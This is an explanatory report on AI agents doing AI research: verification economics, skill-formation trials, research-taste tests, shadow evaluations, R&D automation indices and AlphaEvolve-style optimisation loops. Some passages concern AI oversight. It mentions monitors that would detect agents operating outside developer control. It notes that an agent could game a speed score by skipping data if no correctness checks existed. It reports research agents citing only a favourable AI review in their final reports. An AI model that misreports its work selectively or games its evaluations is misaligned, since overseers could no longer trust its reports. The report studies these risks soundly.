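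Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), written by two Apollo staff, proposes that evaluators test specific claims, such as that monitors cover every internal use of agents, would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and are themselves trustworthy. An embedded evaluator could count the attacks that Anthropic's monitors miss and, if her contract allowed it, publish the number.

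## Which skills people need, and which they lose

The people who read Anthropic's 50 or so weekly cases have to know what normal work looks like, and Sumner could judge the Rust version of Bun because he had created the original. Judgement like this usually comes from years of doing the work by hand. Some economists expect it to become more valuable as agents take over the rest of the work. Experiments with learners suggest that it may also become harder to develop.

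### Why checking could become the scarce skill

When something becomes cheap, people tend to want more of the things used with it, as cheap flights increase demand for hotels. If agents can write software for a few dollars, companies will order more of it, and somebody will still have to decide what each program should do and check whether it does.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theoretical model around this idea. For every task, they compare the cost of having an agent do it with the cost of having a person check the result. The cost of automation falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking depends on people:

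cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a result was right. A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while it may take years to learn whether an investment in a start-up was good. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often tell early how something will turn out. At the same wage, a checker with twice the experience costs half as much per task.

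A company will use an agent if it is cheaper than a worker, and will check the result if checking costs less than the company is willing to spend on safety. This gives four kinds of task, shown here with illustrative examples:

| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is cheaper than a person | "Safe industrial zone", such as fixing a bug that a test can reproduce | "Runaway risk zone", such as drafting a ten-year business strategy |
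| A person is cheaper than an agent | "Human artisan zone", such as mending a leaking pipe | "Pure tacit zone", such as preparing a colleague to become a manager |

As computing power grows, more tasks move into the top row. People's capacity to check work grows slowly if at all, so the paper predicts that the runaway risk zone will expand. It concludes that income will shift towards people who can say what a machine should do, verify what it did and accept liability if it fails.

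The model predicts that companies will pay for checkers where a failure would cost them a lot, as in healthcare or finance, but may use agents without checking elsewhere. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a third of changes ended up with no human review. So a skill can be scarce and useful to society without employers paying more for it.

### What would make the argument fail

The main threat to the argument is that AI could learn the accompanying work too, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse". Whenever an expert corrects an agent or grades its output, she creates an example that can help train the next model. Lopopolo's team did something similar on a small scale when it turned its engineers' taste into automatic checks. One expert could refuse to share what she knows, but her employer can probably buy similar knowledge from someone else.

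Some earlier economic models treat human judgement as a lasting advantage over machines. Catalini and colleagues think the advantage lasts only until someone finds a way to measure the result. They also count any check that a machine can perform, such as a software test, as execution, so the human share is whatever work nobody can yet measure. Their model explains why that work would be valuable but not how much of it there will be, and a very small amount would support few jobs.

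AI could also do the checking for roughly the cost of the computing power. The authors expect this to create false confidence, because a checker that resembles the agent will miss the same kinds of errors. Suppose an agent makes 10 faulty changes. An independent checker that catches 80% of them leaves two. A checker that can't detect five of them and catches 80% of the rest leaves six.

The model assumes that this overlap is large. The evidence from real cases is mixed. The healthcare operator's reviewing agents shared a model family with the agent that wrote her code, but Anthropic's reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past its engineers. If checkers from different companies make mostly different mistakes, human checking will be less scarce than the model predicts.

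### What expertise adds in real sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some evidence on which human skills still matter. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions, and classified them as planning (such as which approach to take and what counts as finished) or execution (such as which files to change). On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

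The model also rated each person's expertise at the specific task, regardless of their job or general ability. It based the rating on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can state exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong at month-end. A senior engineer asking his first question about Rust counts as a beginner.

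A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions by Claude and 600 words of output. One from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words. Experts also succeeded more often:

| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| Verified success after the session ran into trouble | 4% | 15% for experts |
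| Abandoned after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% |

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. Working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to direct the agent well, and mastery adds only a little.

A coding background mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and people in other jobs 29%. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing agents, or may be more likely to say so when they are satisfied.

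That second possibility matters because of how the study defines success. A model judged from the transcript whether the person had achieved their goal. To count the session as a verified success, the model also had to find at least one firm sign of that, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work or the person's explicit confirmation. Anthropic could not see whether anybody used the code afterwards. A session that produced one of the healthcare operator's faulty backup monitors could easily have counted as a verified success.

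The ratings for expertise and success also come from the same transcript. A smooth session gives the user more chance to look competent, and a user whom Claude keeps correcting looks like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value, subject and month, which rules out some other explanations but not this one. The comparison between occupations has a different weakness, because a lawyer who chooses to use Claude Code is probably more comfortable with software than most lawyers. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that knowing the subject helps, but weaker evidence that knowing how to code doesn't.

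Anthropic proposes testing whether models are beginning to supply the judgement themselves by tracking whether expert users' advantage shrinks over time. This would also be a useful test of Catalini and colleagues' argument.

### Writing a specification and judging the evidence

The accountant in Anthropic's example can write good specifications without knowing how to program. Suppose a payroll manager asks an agent for "a report of overtime". The agent has to guess whether travel counts, how to round a quarter of an hour and how to treat a shift that runs past midnight. Someone who has handled complaints about pay will know to settle these points in advance. She can also give the agent a test, for instance that the report must match last March's payroll, which she checked by hand.

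Experts easily overlook this kind of knowledge because they apply it without thinking. Part of the skill is therefore noticing what they take for granted, which people who have trained a junior colleague have probably practised.

Judging the finished work takes a different skill when the result is not something a person can see, such as the healthcare operator's backups. Ferris and Bonilla found that the operator did not need to follow every technical decision, but she did need to know what each check had actually observed and what it could prove. Her monitors' failures raised four questions that anyone could ask about an automatic check:

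- Does it look at the result that matters, or at something easier to measure?
- Is there evidence that it ran?
- Would anyone notice if some of its results were missing?
- How much damage could it do if it were wrong?

These questions are easy to learn but harder to answer. For example, to find out whether a backup is usable, someone has to know that the real test is restoring it. The operator learned much of this from failures on a live system, which is a risky way to learn.

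### A trial of learning with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people still learn when AI helps them with an unfamiliar task. They gave 52 programmers two small tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used, which runs several operations at once. Half could use a chat assistant that saw their code and would write the full answer if asked. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI.

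People with the AI assistant took 23 minutes on average and those without it took 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial may understate the time saved. Four people without AI ran out of time, so their times were capped at the 35-minute limit. In an earlier pilot, the AI group was clearly faster, but many people without AI were struggling with ordinary Python syntax, so the researchers added hints for the main trial.

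On the quiz, the AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is about 15 percentage points, although the paper reports 17%, and the summary by Anthropic, which supported the research, gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. If scores were normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the group without AI would outscore one from the AI group about seven times in ten. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, the skill a supervisor of agents needs most.

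People without AI probably learned more about errors because they ran into more of them. The typical participant without AI had three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. Fixing some of those errors required understanding how Trio works.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
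|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |

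The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the average person without AI, and took slightly less time. The two who asked for code first and then questioned the assistant about it scored best, but two people are too few to support a recommendation. Participants also chose how to work, so the more curious or capable ones may have chosen to ask questions. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

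Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. Those without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. The trial is therefore some evidence about experienced programmers learning a new tool, as well as about beginners. It lasted about an hour, and the researchers paid people a flat fee and told them to work as fast as they could, so it can't show what someone would remember after a month of using Trio at work.

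### When the agent writes the code

Shen and Tamkin expected an agent to harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because an agent requires less effort from its user. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues tested an agent in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), but they measured whether people understood their own code, not whether they had learned a new skill. They had 54 computer science students build a web page for a five-by-five variant of noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. No group worked without AI.

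Students who used the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. But they did much worse than the other students on an unannounced test of 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a certain line changed.

Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to the page, this time using only the limited chatbot. The agent's users still did a little better, but they had lost most of their earlier lead. Among students whose first pages were equally good, those who had written their own code extended them better. The researchers conclude that the agent gave its users a better first page but a weaker understanding of it, and that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

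That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison may exaggerate the harm. A student who built an equally good page without an agent was probably already a stronger programmer, and a 12-question background quiz can only partly correct for this. Students who used the agent also had only five minutes to get used to the chatbot, while the others had already used it for up to 50 minutes.

Reviewing the agent's work had limited benefit. Users who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who accepted them automatically. Those who reviewed file by file also knew more at the start, and still scored below the average of the students who wrote their own code. Most prompts copied the requirements from the task description.

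Students noticed that they understood less with the agent, but they still preferred it. One asked, "What's the point of learning all this" if AI can build it. The question is reasonable for a page that nobody will ever need to change. Balepur and colleagues accept that speed may be enough for a personal project, but someone who will have to explain the code, or repair it when the agent fails, also needs to understand it.

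Shen and Tamkin measured how well people learned a new tool, and Balepur and colleagues measured how well people understood code they had just produced. Neither trial followed people for long or shows whether experts lose skills they already have, as Bainbridge's argument about automation predicts. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) tried to fill this gap with existing student data, and found that students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. The researchers could not attribute the difference to AI, because exams and assignments differ in many other ways. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that newer groups of learners practise differently from older ones in a way that fits the use of AI, but says its tests don't establish that AI is the cause.

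### The apprenticeship problem

Juniors have traditionally learned judgement by doing simple work that a senior colleague then corrected. A new programmer fixes small bugs for two years and comes to recognise the mistakes that cause them. Agents are good at small bugs, so a company may have little reason to give them to her. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Missing Junior Loop" and describe it with a simple formula for the level of experience that a person reaches in the long run:

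long-run experience = (time on routine work + time on deliberate practice) / rate of forgetting

A programmer who spends 60% of her time on routine work and loses 10% of her experience each year would end up with the equivalent of six years' full-time experience (0.6 ÷ 0.1). If agents cut her routine work to 10% of her time, she would end up with one year's worth. Under the model's formula, having her check a result would then cost six times as much at the same wage. She could make up the difference by practising for half her working time.

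Routine work used to pay for much of this training, because a junior developer's bug fixes were worth something to the company even if a senior could have done them faster. Practice exercises produce nothing the company can sell, and a competitor can hire the junior away once she is skilled. Each company therefore has a reason to let others do the training, though all of them will need experienced people later.

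The formula questionably assumes that supervising agents teaches a person nothing. The trials suggest that people learn less when AI does the writing, but those who questioned the assistant about its code learned a lot. A junior who has to explain an agent's change before merging it might keep much of the benefit of the old system. The paper also suggests that AI could speed up training by generating realistic practice cases. It adds that these cases can only teach people to handle situations somebody already understands well enough to simulate, and that supervisors are most useful in situations nobody understands that well.

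The problem predates language models. Catalini and colleagues cite Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery, in which the new equipment left trainee surgeons to pick up essential skills through "shadow learning". They also cite an experiment in which people working with an AI partner sent 18% fewer social messages than people working with another person. If juniors learn partly by chatting to colleagues, they may lose some of that learning as well.

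### Young workers in exposed jobs

If companies are already giving junior work to agents, employment among young people should show it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which, according to Catalini and colleagues, found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment in this group 19% below that of its peers, though the update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

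A relative decline is measured against a comparison group, so the number of jobs may have fallen by a different amount. If employment in the comparison group grew by 5%, a 16% relative decline would mean that young workers' employment fell by about 12%. The figures don't show whether companies dismissed young people or hired fewer of them.

The 2025 study found that the decline was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do the work for them. Employment held steady or grew where they use it to support their own judgement. This pattern is the strongest evidence for the explanation that agents are replacing juniors.

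Other explanations could account for at least part of the gap:

- Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic, when borrowing was cheap, and cut back when interest rates rose. Software is also among the occupations most exposed to AI, so a general slump in the industry could look like an effect of AI.
- Employers may be holding back in anticipation of what AI will do. In McKinsey's survey, far more respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce than later reported that it had.
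- AI may have made it harder to pick out good applicants. In Balepur and colleagues' trial, a student's background knowledge predicted how good the first page was only among those without the agent. An employer who sets a take-home exercise may no longer learn much from it, and may prefer people with a track record.

The right response depends on which explanation is correct. If high interest rates caused the decline, hiring should recover as borrowing gets cheaper. If employers can't tell applicants apart, supervised tests would help. If agents are doing the work juniors used to learn from, neither change will bring those jobs back, and companies will have to pay for training that they used to get almost free. Researchers could help separate these causes by comparing junior hiring at companies that adopted agents with junior hiring at similar companies in the same industry that did not,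 since both groups face the same interest rates.

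## Choosing problems and judging results in AI research

Researchers often use the term "research taste" for the sense, gained through experience, of which problems are worth pursuing, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Suppose a team has forty ideas for making a model better at arithmetic and enough computing power to test three. The researchers need taste to pick the three, to tell whether an improvement of half a percentage point is real, and to drop a failing idea before spending a month on it.

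Anthropic says people have the advantage in taste "for now". Its agents can already write the code, run the experiment and produce the result with almost no human time. Whether they will also learn to choose the experiment is mostly a matter of opinion, but Anthropic and a team led from Princeton University have tried to test parts of the question.

### Anthropic's next-step test

Anthropic collected Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which one of its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session it found a moment where the researcher took a direction that sent the work off course before it recovered, for a total of 129 moments.

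Anthropic then showed various Claude models only the work from before the detour and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher in 51% of the 129 moments, or about 66. Claude Mythos Preview reached 64%, or about 83, in April 2026. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only a few times in a hundred, so the newer model is probably better at this test.

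Anthropic picked the moments where the researcher had gone wrong, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Similarly, a fairly weak chess program would often find a better move than a grandmaster if it were tested only on positions where she had blundered. Anthropic makes the same point and uses the human choice as a fixed baseline for comparing one model with the next.

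Anthropic reports in a footnote that it ran the same test on 127 other moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, to check whether the judge simply favoured Claude's suggestions. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time in these cases, which shows how much the choice of moments matters.

The two figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen if a model made every decision. If a share d of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong, the model's suggestion is better this often:

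share of decisions where the model does better = 0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)

This exceeds one half only when d is above about 0.68, so the model would do better most of the time only if it replaced somebody who went wrong in more than two-thirds of her decisions. The estimate assumes that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview and that every decision is either a detour or a strong move, though many must lie in between.

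A researcher could instead ask the model for a second opinion and ignore it when she disagrees. That would help only if she could recognise the better suggestion, which itself takes taste.

### Good decisions with bad outcomes

The judge knew how each session ended, which the researcher could not know when choosing. Suppose a crash is 60% likely to come from a damaged data file and 40% likely to come from a hardware setting, and each takes an hour to check. Checking the file first is the right decision. If the setting turns out to be the cause, the hour spent on the file looks wasted, and a model that guessed the setting looks wiser than the researcher.

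A fairer test would pick moments at random, hide the outcome from the judge and, where possible, try both suggestions to see which worked. This would take far more resources than asking a model to judge the suggestions.

The decisions in the test are also small, since each concerns the next step in an investigation that somebody had already decided was worthwhile. Anthropic reasonably argues that daily research is largely a chain of such decisions, but a researcher can make sensible ones for six months while working on a question that nobody needed answered.

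### Two research questions without a published answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents whole projects. They took the central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not find the answer online or remember it from training. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the authors without seeing their work.

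One question was about the personas that language models take on and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model is meant to handle. For each, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for graphics processors, and web access. It could start other agents to help. The questions contained no hints about which approaches had worked.

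The agents did all the engineering without help. They read the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced formatted papers. People stepped in three times, to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by a day and to ask for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about likely failures expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

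The original authors rejected both papers. On the conference's scale from one to six, the persona paper scored two and the paper on tables scored one. Reviewers found the data and experiments poorly chosen and the writing hard to follow. The agent working on tables tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

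The work had some value. The persona agent found that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it behave badly more widely, a result the team considered potentially interesting. Both authors found the literature reviews impressive.

### Where the agents went wrong

The agents' first ideas were good, and both authors said the ideas resembled their own early approaches to the problem. The agents ran into trouble when an idea failed its first test.

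Each agent tried its most ambitious idea first, on a small set of hand-picked or artificial data. When the result was disappointing, it concluded that the idea was wrong and moved on to something safer. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and never changed direction again, though it had more than four days left.

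Small experiments often miss real effects. If a quick test has only a 30% chance of detecting that an idea works, an agent that drops every idea after one failed test will discard about 70% of the good ones. An experienced researcher would often repeat the test with more data before giving up, at least on the idea she cared about most.

The agents also received plenty of criticism and used it badly. A reviewing agent and several outside AI tools read the papers over many rounds of revision. The reviewing agent, which saw only the finished draft, never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised. But it mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike. They added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers accurately described how little the agents had found. When one outside tool recommended accepting an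 early draft, both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports, although the other reviewers were much more critical.

More money or time would probably not have helped. Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent, and one declared the project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. They also forgot instructions as the days went by. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so the conference would have rejected them without review.

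The agents made reasonable small corrections, such as rerunning an experiment or adding a check, which are the kind of decisions that Anthropic's next-step test measures. But neither agent decided that the whole project had gone wrong and started again, though each could have given the question to a new agent that knew nothing of the failed attempts. A model could therefore do well on Anthropic's test and still produce a bad paper.

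Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, to see whether the result depended on the model or the software around it. It found a real set of shifting data to work with, which the first agent had hardly used. But it spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying one hypothesis after another, with only a few hundred dollars going to writing. Like the first agent, it made no original contribution.

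### How much two rejections prove

Two papers are a very small sample, and each agent's reviewer knew that an AI had written the paper. He had also already answered the same question himself and may have preferred his own approach. Some members of the core team are known for thinking that AI systems are unlikely to improve themselves out of control soon, and they disclose this as a possible bias. However, the human reviewers' complaints are specific, and the AI reviewers shared many of them.

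The design may have encouraged some of the failures. The agents had to hand in a paper and could not report failure, so writing up a negative result was one of the few ways to finish. The software fault also interrupted one run 14 times and the other five times, and the agent lost some of its memory of the project each time. The team doubts this mattered much, because the agent with fewer interruptions made the same mistakes.

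The study also had no human comparison. The original authors worked for months and used far more computing power, while the agents had six days. A capable researcher with six days might also have written a paper that deserved rejection, but probably wouldn't have left half the budget unspent. The study shows that these agents could not do work of conference quality, but not how far they fell short of a person with the same time and money.

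The team could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic limits what it can do in frontier AI research. The team plans to repeat the experiment with newer models and more papers. The agents also started from questions that people had already judged worth asking, so even a good result would not have shown whether agents can choose good problems.

### A scale for who does the work

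A laboratory can measure how much of its everyday research AI models do, instead of testing them on chosen problems. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a database of American jobs, is by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It lists more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and uses a six-level scale to rate how far current AI automates each one. Anthropic labels the levels AL0 to AL5. The table's illustrative examples concern a comparison of two ways to train a model.

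| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing useful | The researcher does the whole comparison |
| AL1, marginal | Helps now and then | It looks up a formula |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything | It writes one of the scripts |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | It runs each stage, and the researcher decides what comes next |
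| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises and approves | Asked which method is better, it designs and runs the comparison |
| AL5, autonomous | Does everything with little or no human involvement | It notices that the training method is poor, tests others and adopts one |

Anthropic used this scale for its R&D Automation Index, published in the same September post as its monitoring figures. It had Claude rate the company's research and development work from internal records, which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, included Slack messages. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that more than 90% was at AL3 or above, so roughly two-thirds was at AL3. None of the measured work was at AL5.

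The ratings depend heavily on judgement. Epoch AI calls its own use of the scale "quite subjective", and Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. If Claude overrates Claude's work by the same amount every month, the 26% is too high but the rise is still real. The records may also mislead Claude, because an engineer is more likely to announce that Claude finished a job than to list the times she had to correct it.

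The share of work that AI leads can also rise without AI taking over anything people used to do. Suppose a team does 100 pieces of work a month and Claude leads one of them. If Claude then leads 34 extra small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, it leads 35 of 134, or 26%. In one example of such extra work from Anthropic, Claude made over 800 fixes in April to reduce a type of error, a job that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. If the index counts work as it happens, part of the increase could come from jobs like this. Rating the same list of tasks each month would avoid the problem.

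The definition of AL4 is the bigger difficulty for the argument about taste. At AL4, a person makes the request, corrects the course and approves the result, so Claude could lead every piece of research at Anthropic while people chose every problem and judged every answer. Only AL5, where an AI finds the problem itself, would show that AI had taken over the first part of taste, and the figure for AL5 is still zero.

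This also weakens forecasts based on the index. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. The mid-2027 prediction continues a trend in the data, but the end-of-year prediction requires a move from AL4 to AL5, for which there is no trend to continue.

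Epoch AI tried to separate out the tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to try a promising training recipe at a larger scale, because people disagree about when AI will be able to do them. The index would be much more informative about this disagreement if Anthropic published ratings for those tasks alone.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI is also trying to automate research. In *Research acceleration*, an update published in early September, it said that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities.

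This is close to AL4, and the word "intern" fits because interns aren't expected to choose a laboratory's next project. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. Agents therefore finished less than half of the successful tasks alone, and an even smaller share of all tasks of that length, since the figure excludes failures. For example, if 80 of 100 tasks succeeded and 55% of those needed help, agents would have completed 36 alone.

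The figure is useful because it counts how often somebody had to step in, which Anthropic's rating doesn't show. Under that rating, an agent that completes most of a task and needs one correction can still count as leading it. But the interventions could be anything from supplying a missing password to correcting a wrong interpretation of the results, and only the second kind reveals much about judgement.

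OpenAI's next target is a system that can make progress on research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes OpenAI as saying it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

### Will taste stay human?

The main argument that taste will remain a human contribution is that feedback on it is slow and unclear. Models improve fastest when someone can score their attempts, and Anthropic's models already do very well at experiments with a goal and a score fixed in advance. It may take years to learn whether a team chose the right research problem, and even then it is hard to know what would have happened if the team had chosen another. Catalini and colleagues' formula leads to the same conclusion, since checking costs most where feedback is slowest. Anthropic accepts that the judgement that separates a great researcher from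 a competent one might not come from more computing power and data, though it thinks this unlikely.

Anthropic is inclined to think that taste may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. It points out that models learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles, which people once thought were beyond them. These examples include only abilities that models did acquire, so they can't show how often this happens. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, and Anthropic calls it an early signal.

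Taste could also become easier to train than the argument from feedback suggests. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train models through trial and reward. The reviewers in their study rightly rejected both papers, but because both were bad, the result doesn't rule out that they reject everything. Giving them the original authors' papers too, without saying who wrote which, would be a simple way to test this.

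Researchers may be supplying training examples too. Anthropic's two sets of test cases together contain 256 moments in which a skilled person chose a next step, along with the outcome. A laboratory whose researchers work through agents all day collects such records as a by-product, and the "Codifier's Curse" that Catalini and colleagues describe would apply to people who design experiments as well as those who write code.

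### Whether taste matters as much as researchers think

If a team can run enough experiments, it depends less on choosing good ideas. Suppose a researcher with good taste picks ideas that work 30% of the time, and a model picks ideas that work 10% of the time. She would get three successes from ten tests, and the model would get ten from 100. But if each had only enough computing power for 20 tests, she would get six successes and the model would get two. Taste therefore matters most for experiments on the largest models, which use the most computing power. Someone also has to recognise which ideas worked, and the agents in the shadow evaluations did this poorly.

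Anthropic argues that most progress in AI is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and ideas that change the whole field come years apart. Anthropic concludes that each researcher will steer far more work than before, even if Claude never develops good research taste.

The growth in code is ambiguous evidence on whether judgement limits AI research. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Thomas Kwa, who works with METR, argues that faster coding could not raise the amount of code by much if the other parts of the job were a strict bottleneck. An engineer who spent half her time coding could at most double her output, even if coding took no time at all. So the eightfold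 rise means either that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of judgement, or that much of the code is worth less than before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Another passage in the discussion supports the second explanation, as its writer can test more product ideas than before but finds good ones about as often.

In an assessment of Anthropic published in November, METR estimated that the company's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. According to thezvi, METR heard that the gain came mainly from AI assisting people, with only a small part from AI working alone. Progress can therefore speed up a great deal while people still make the decisions.

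The Indian Express reports that staff who used the most capable internal model felt about 12 times as productive on average. People tend to overestimate such gains, but if the real gain is even half that, something other than the speed of individual researchers must be limiting the models' progress. Possible limits include a shortage of good ideas and a shortage of computing power. METR saw no evidence that either would become a serious bottleneck within 12 months, but was not confident about this.

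METR cautioned that the acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that software can grade, and not to "messy" ones, according to NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Choosing a research problem is a messy task. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish took METR to mean that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, although METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

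## Feedback loops in which AI improves parts of AI development

Software can score some of the work of building AI, for example by timing how long a program takes to train a model. On tasks like this, an AI can work in a closed loop, proposing a change, getting a score and trying again without a person at each step. Google has used such loops to speed up the training of its models, and Anthropic has used them to test Claude and to look for ways of making models behave more safely. In all the cases below, people chose the problem and the score.

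### How a closed loop works

A person sets up the loop by supplying a starting program and an evaluator, which is software that tests a program and returns a number. The loop then runs through five steps:

1. Proposal: a language model reads some of the better programs so far and writes a changed version.
2. Run: the system runs the new program.
3. Score: the evaluator measures the result and rejects any program that gives wrong answers.
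4. Selection: the system keeps the programs that did best.
5. Repeat: the model uses those programs as the starting point for its next proposals.

Suppose a training program takes 60 minutes and the model proposes three changes. The first version takes 70 minutes, the second takes 55, and the third takes 40 but trains a worse model. The evaluator rejects the third version, and the next round starts from the second.

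If the system keeps only the fastest program, every later proposal is a variation on it and the search can get stuck. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains how AlphaEvolve, Google's version of the loop, avoids this. AlphaEvolve ranks programs by score but also preserves variety, for instance in length and complexity, because a short, slower program may be the better one to build on.

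### Making training code faster

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The new code must pass the same correctness checks as the old. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times faster.

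The checks are essential because, without them, an agent could double the training speed just by skipping half the data.

Anthropic warns against reading the 52 as a real gain in training speed, because the number depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. The comparison between models is more reliable, since they all began with the same code. Anthropic's account gives the researcher's time but not Claude's, so it doesn't show how much faster Claude worked.

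METR has tested agents on code with much less room for improvement, from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimated from interviews and a model's judgement that people had spent roughly 16 hours on each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that didn't work.

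That estimate is very uncertain, but it shows how much the starting point matters. A fourfold speed-up is about 140 successive gains of 1%, which would take some 2,200 hours at 16 hours each. On Anthropic's test, a researcher gets the same speed-up in a day or less.

METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve a version of the speedrun code that was already heavily optimised. The models made only small contributions. But at METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, a person would also have gained only about 4% for that money, so the agents' results look better against that baseline than against the figure of 52.

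### AlphaEvolve

Google had already used a loop like this on its own systems. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a fast Gemini model produced many ideas while a stronger one produced fewer but better ones. One target was a kernel, a small piece of code that does much of the heavy calculation, in this case multiplying large tables of numbers. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up the multiplication, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

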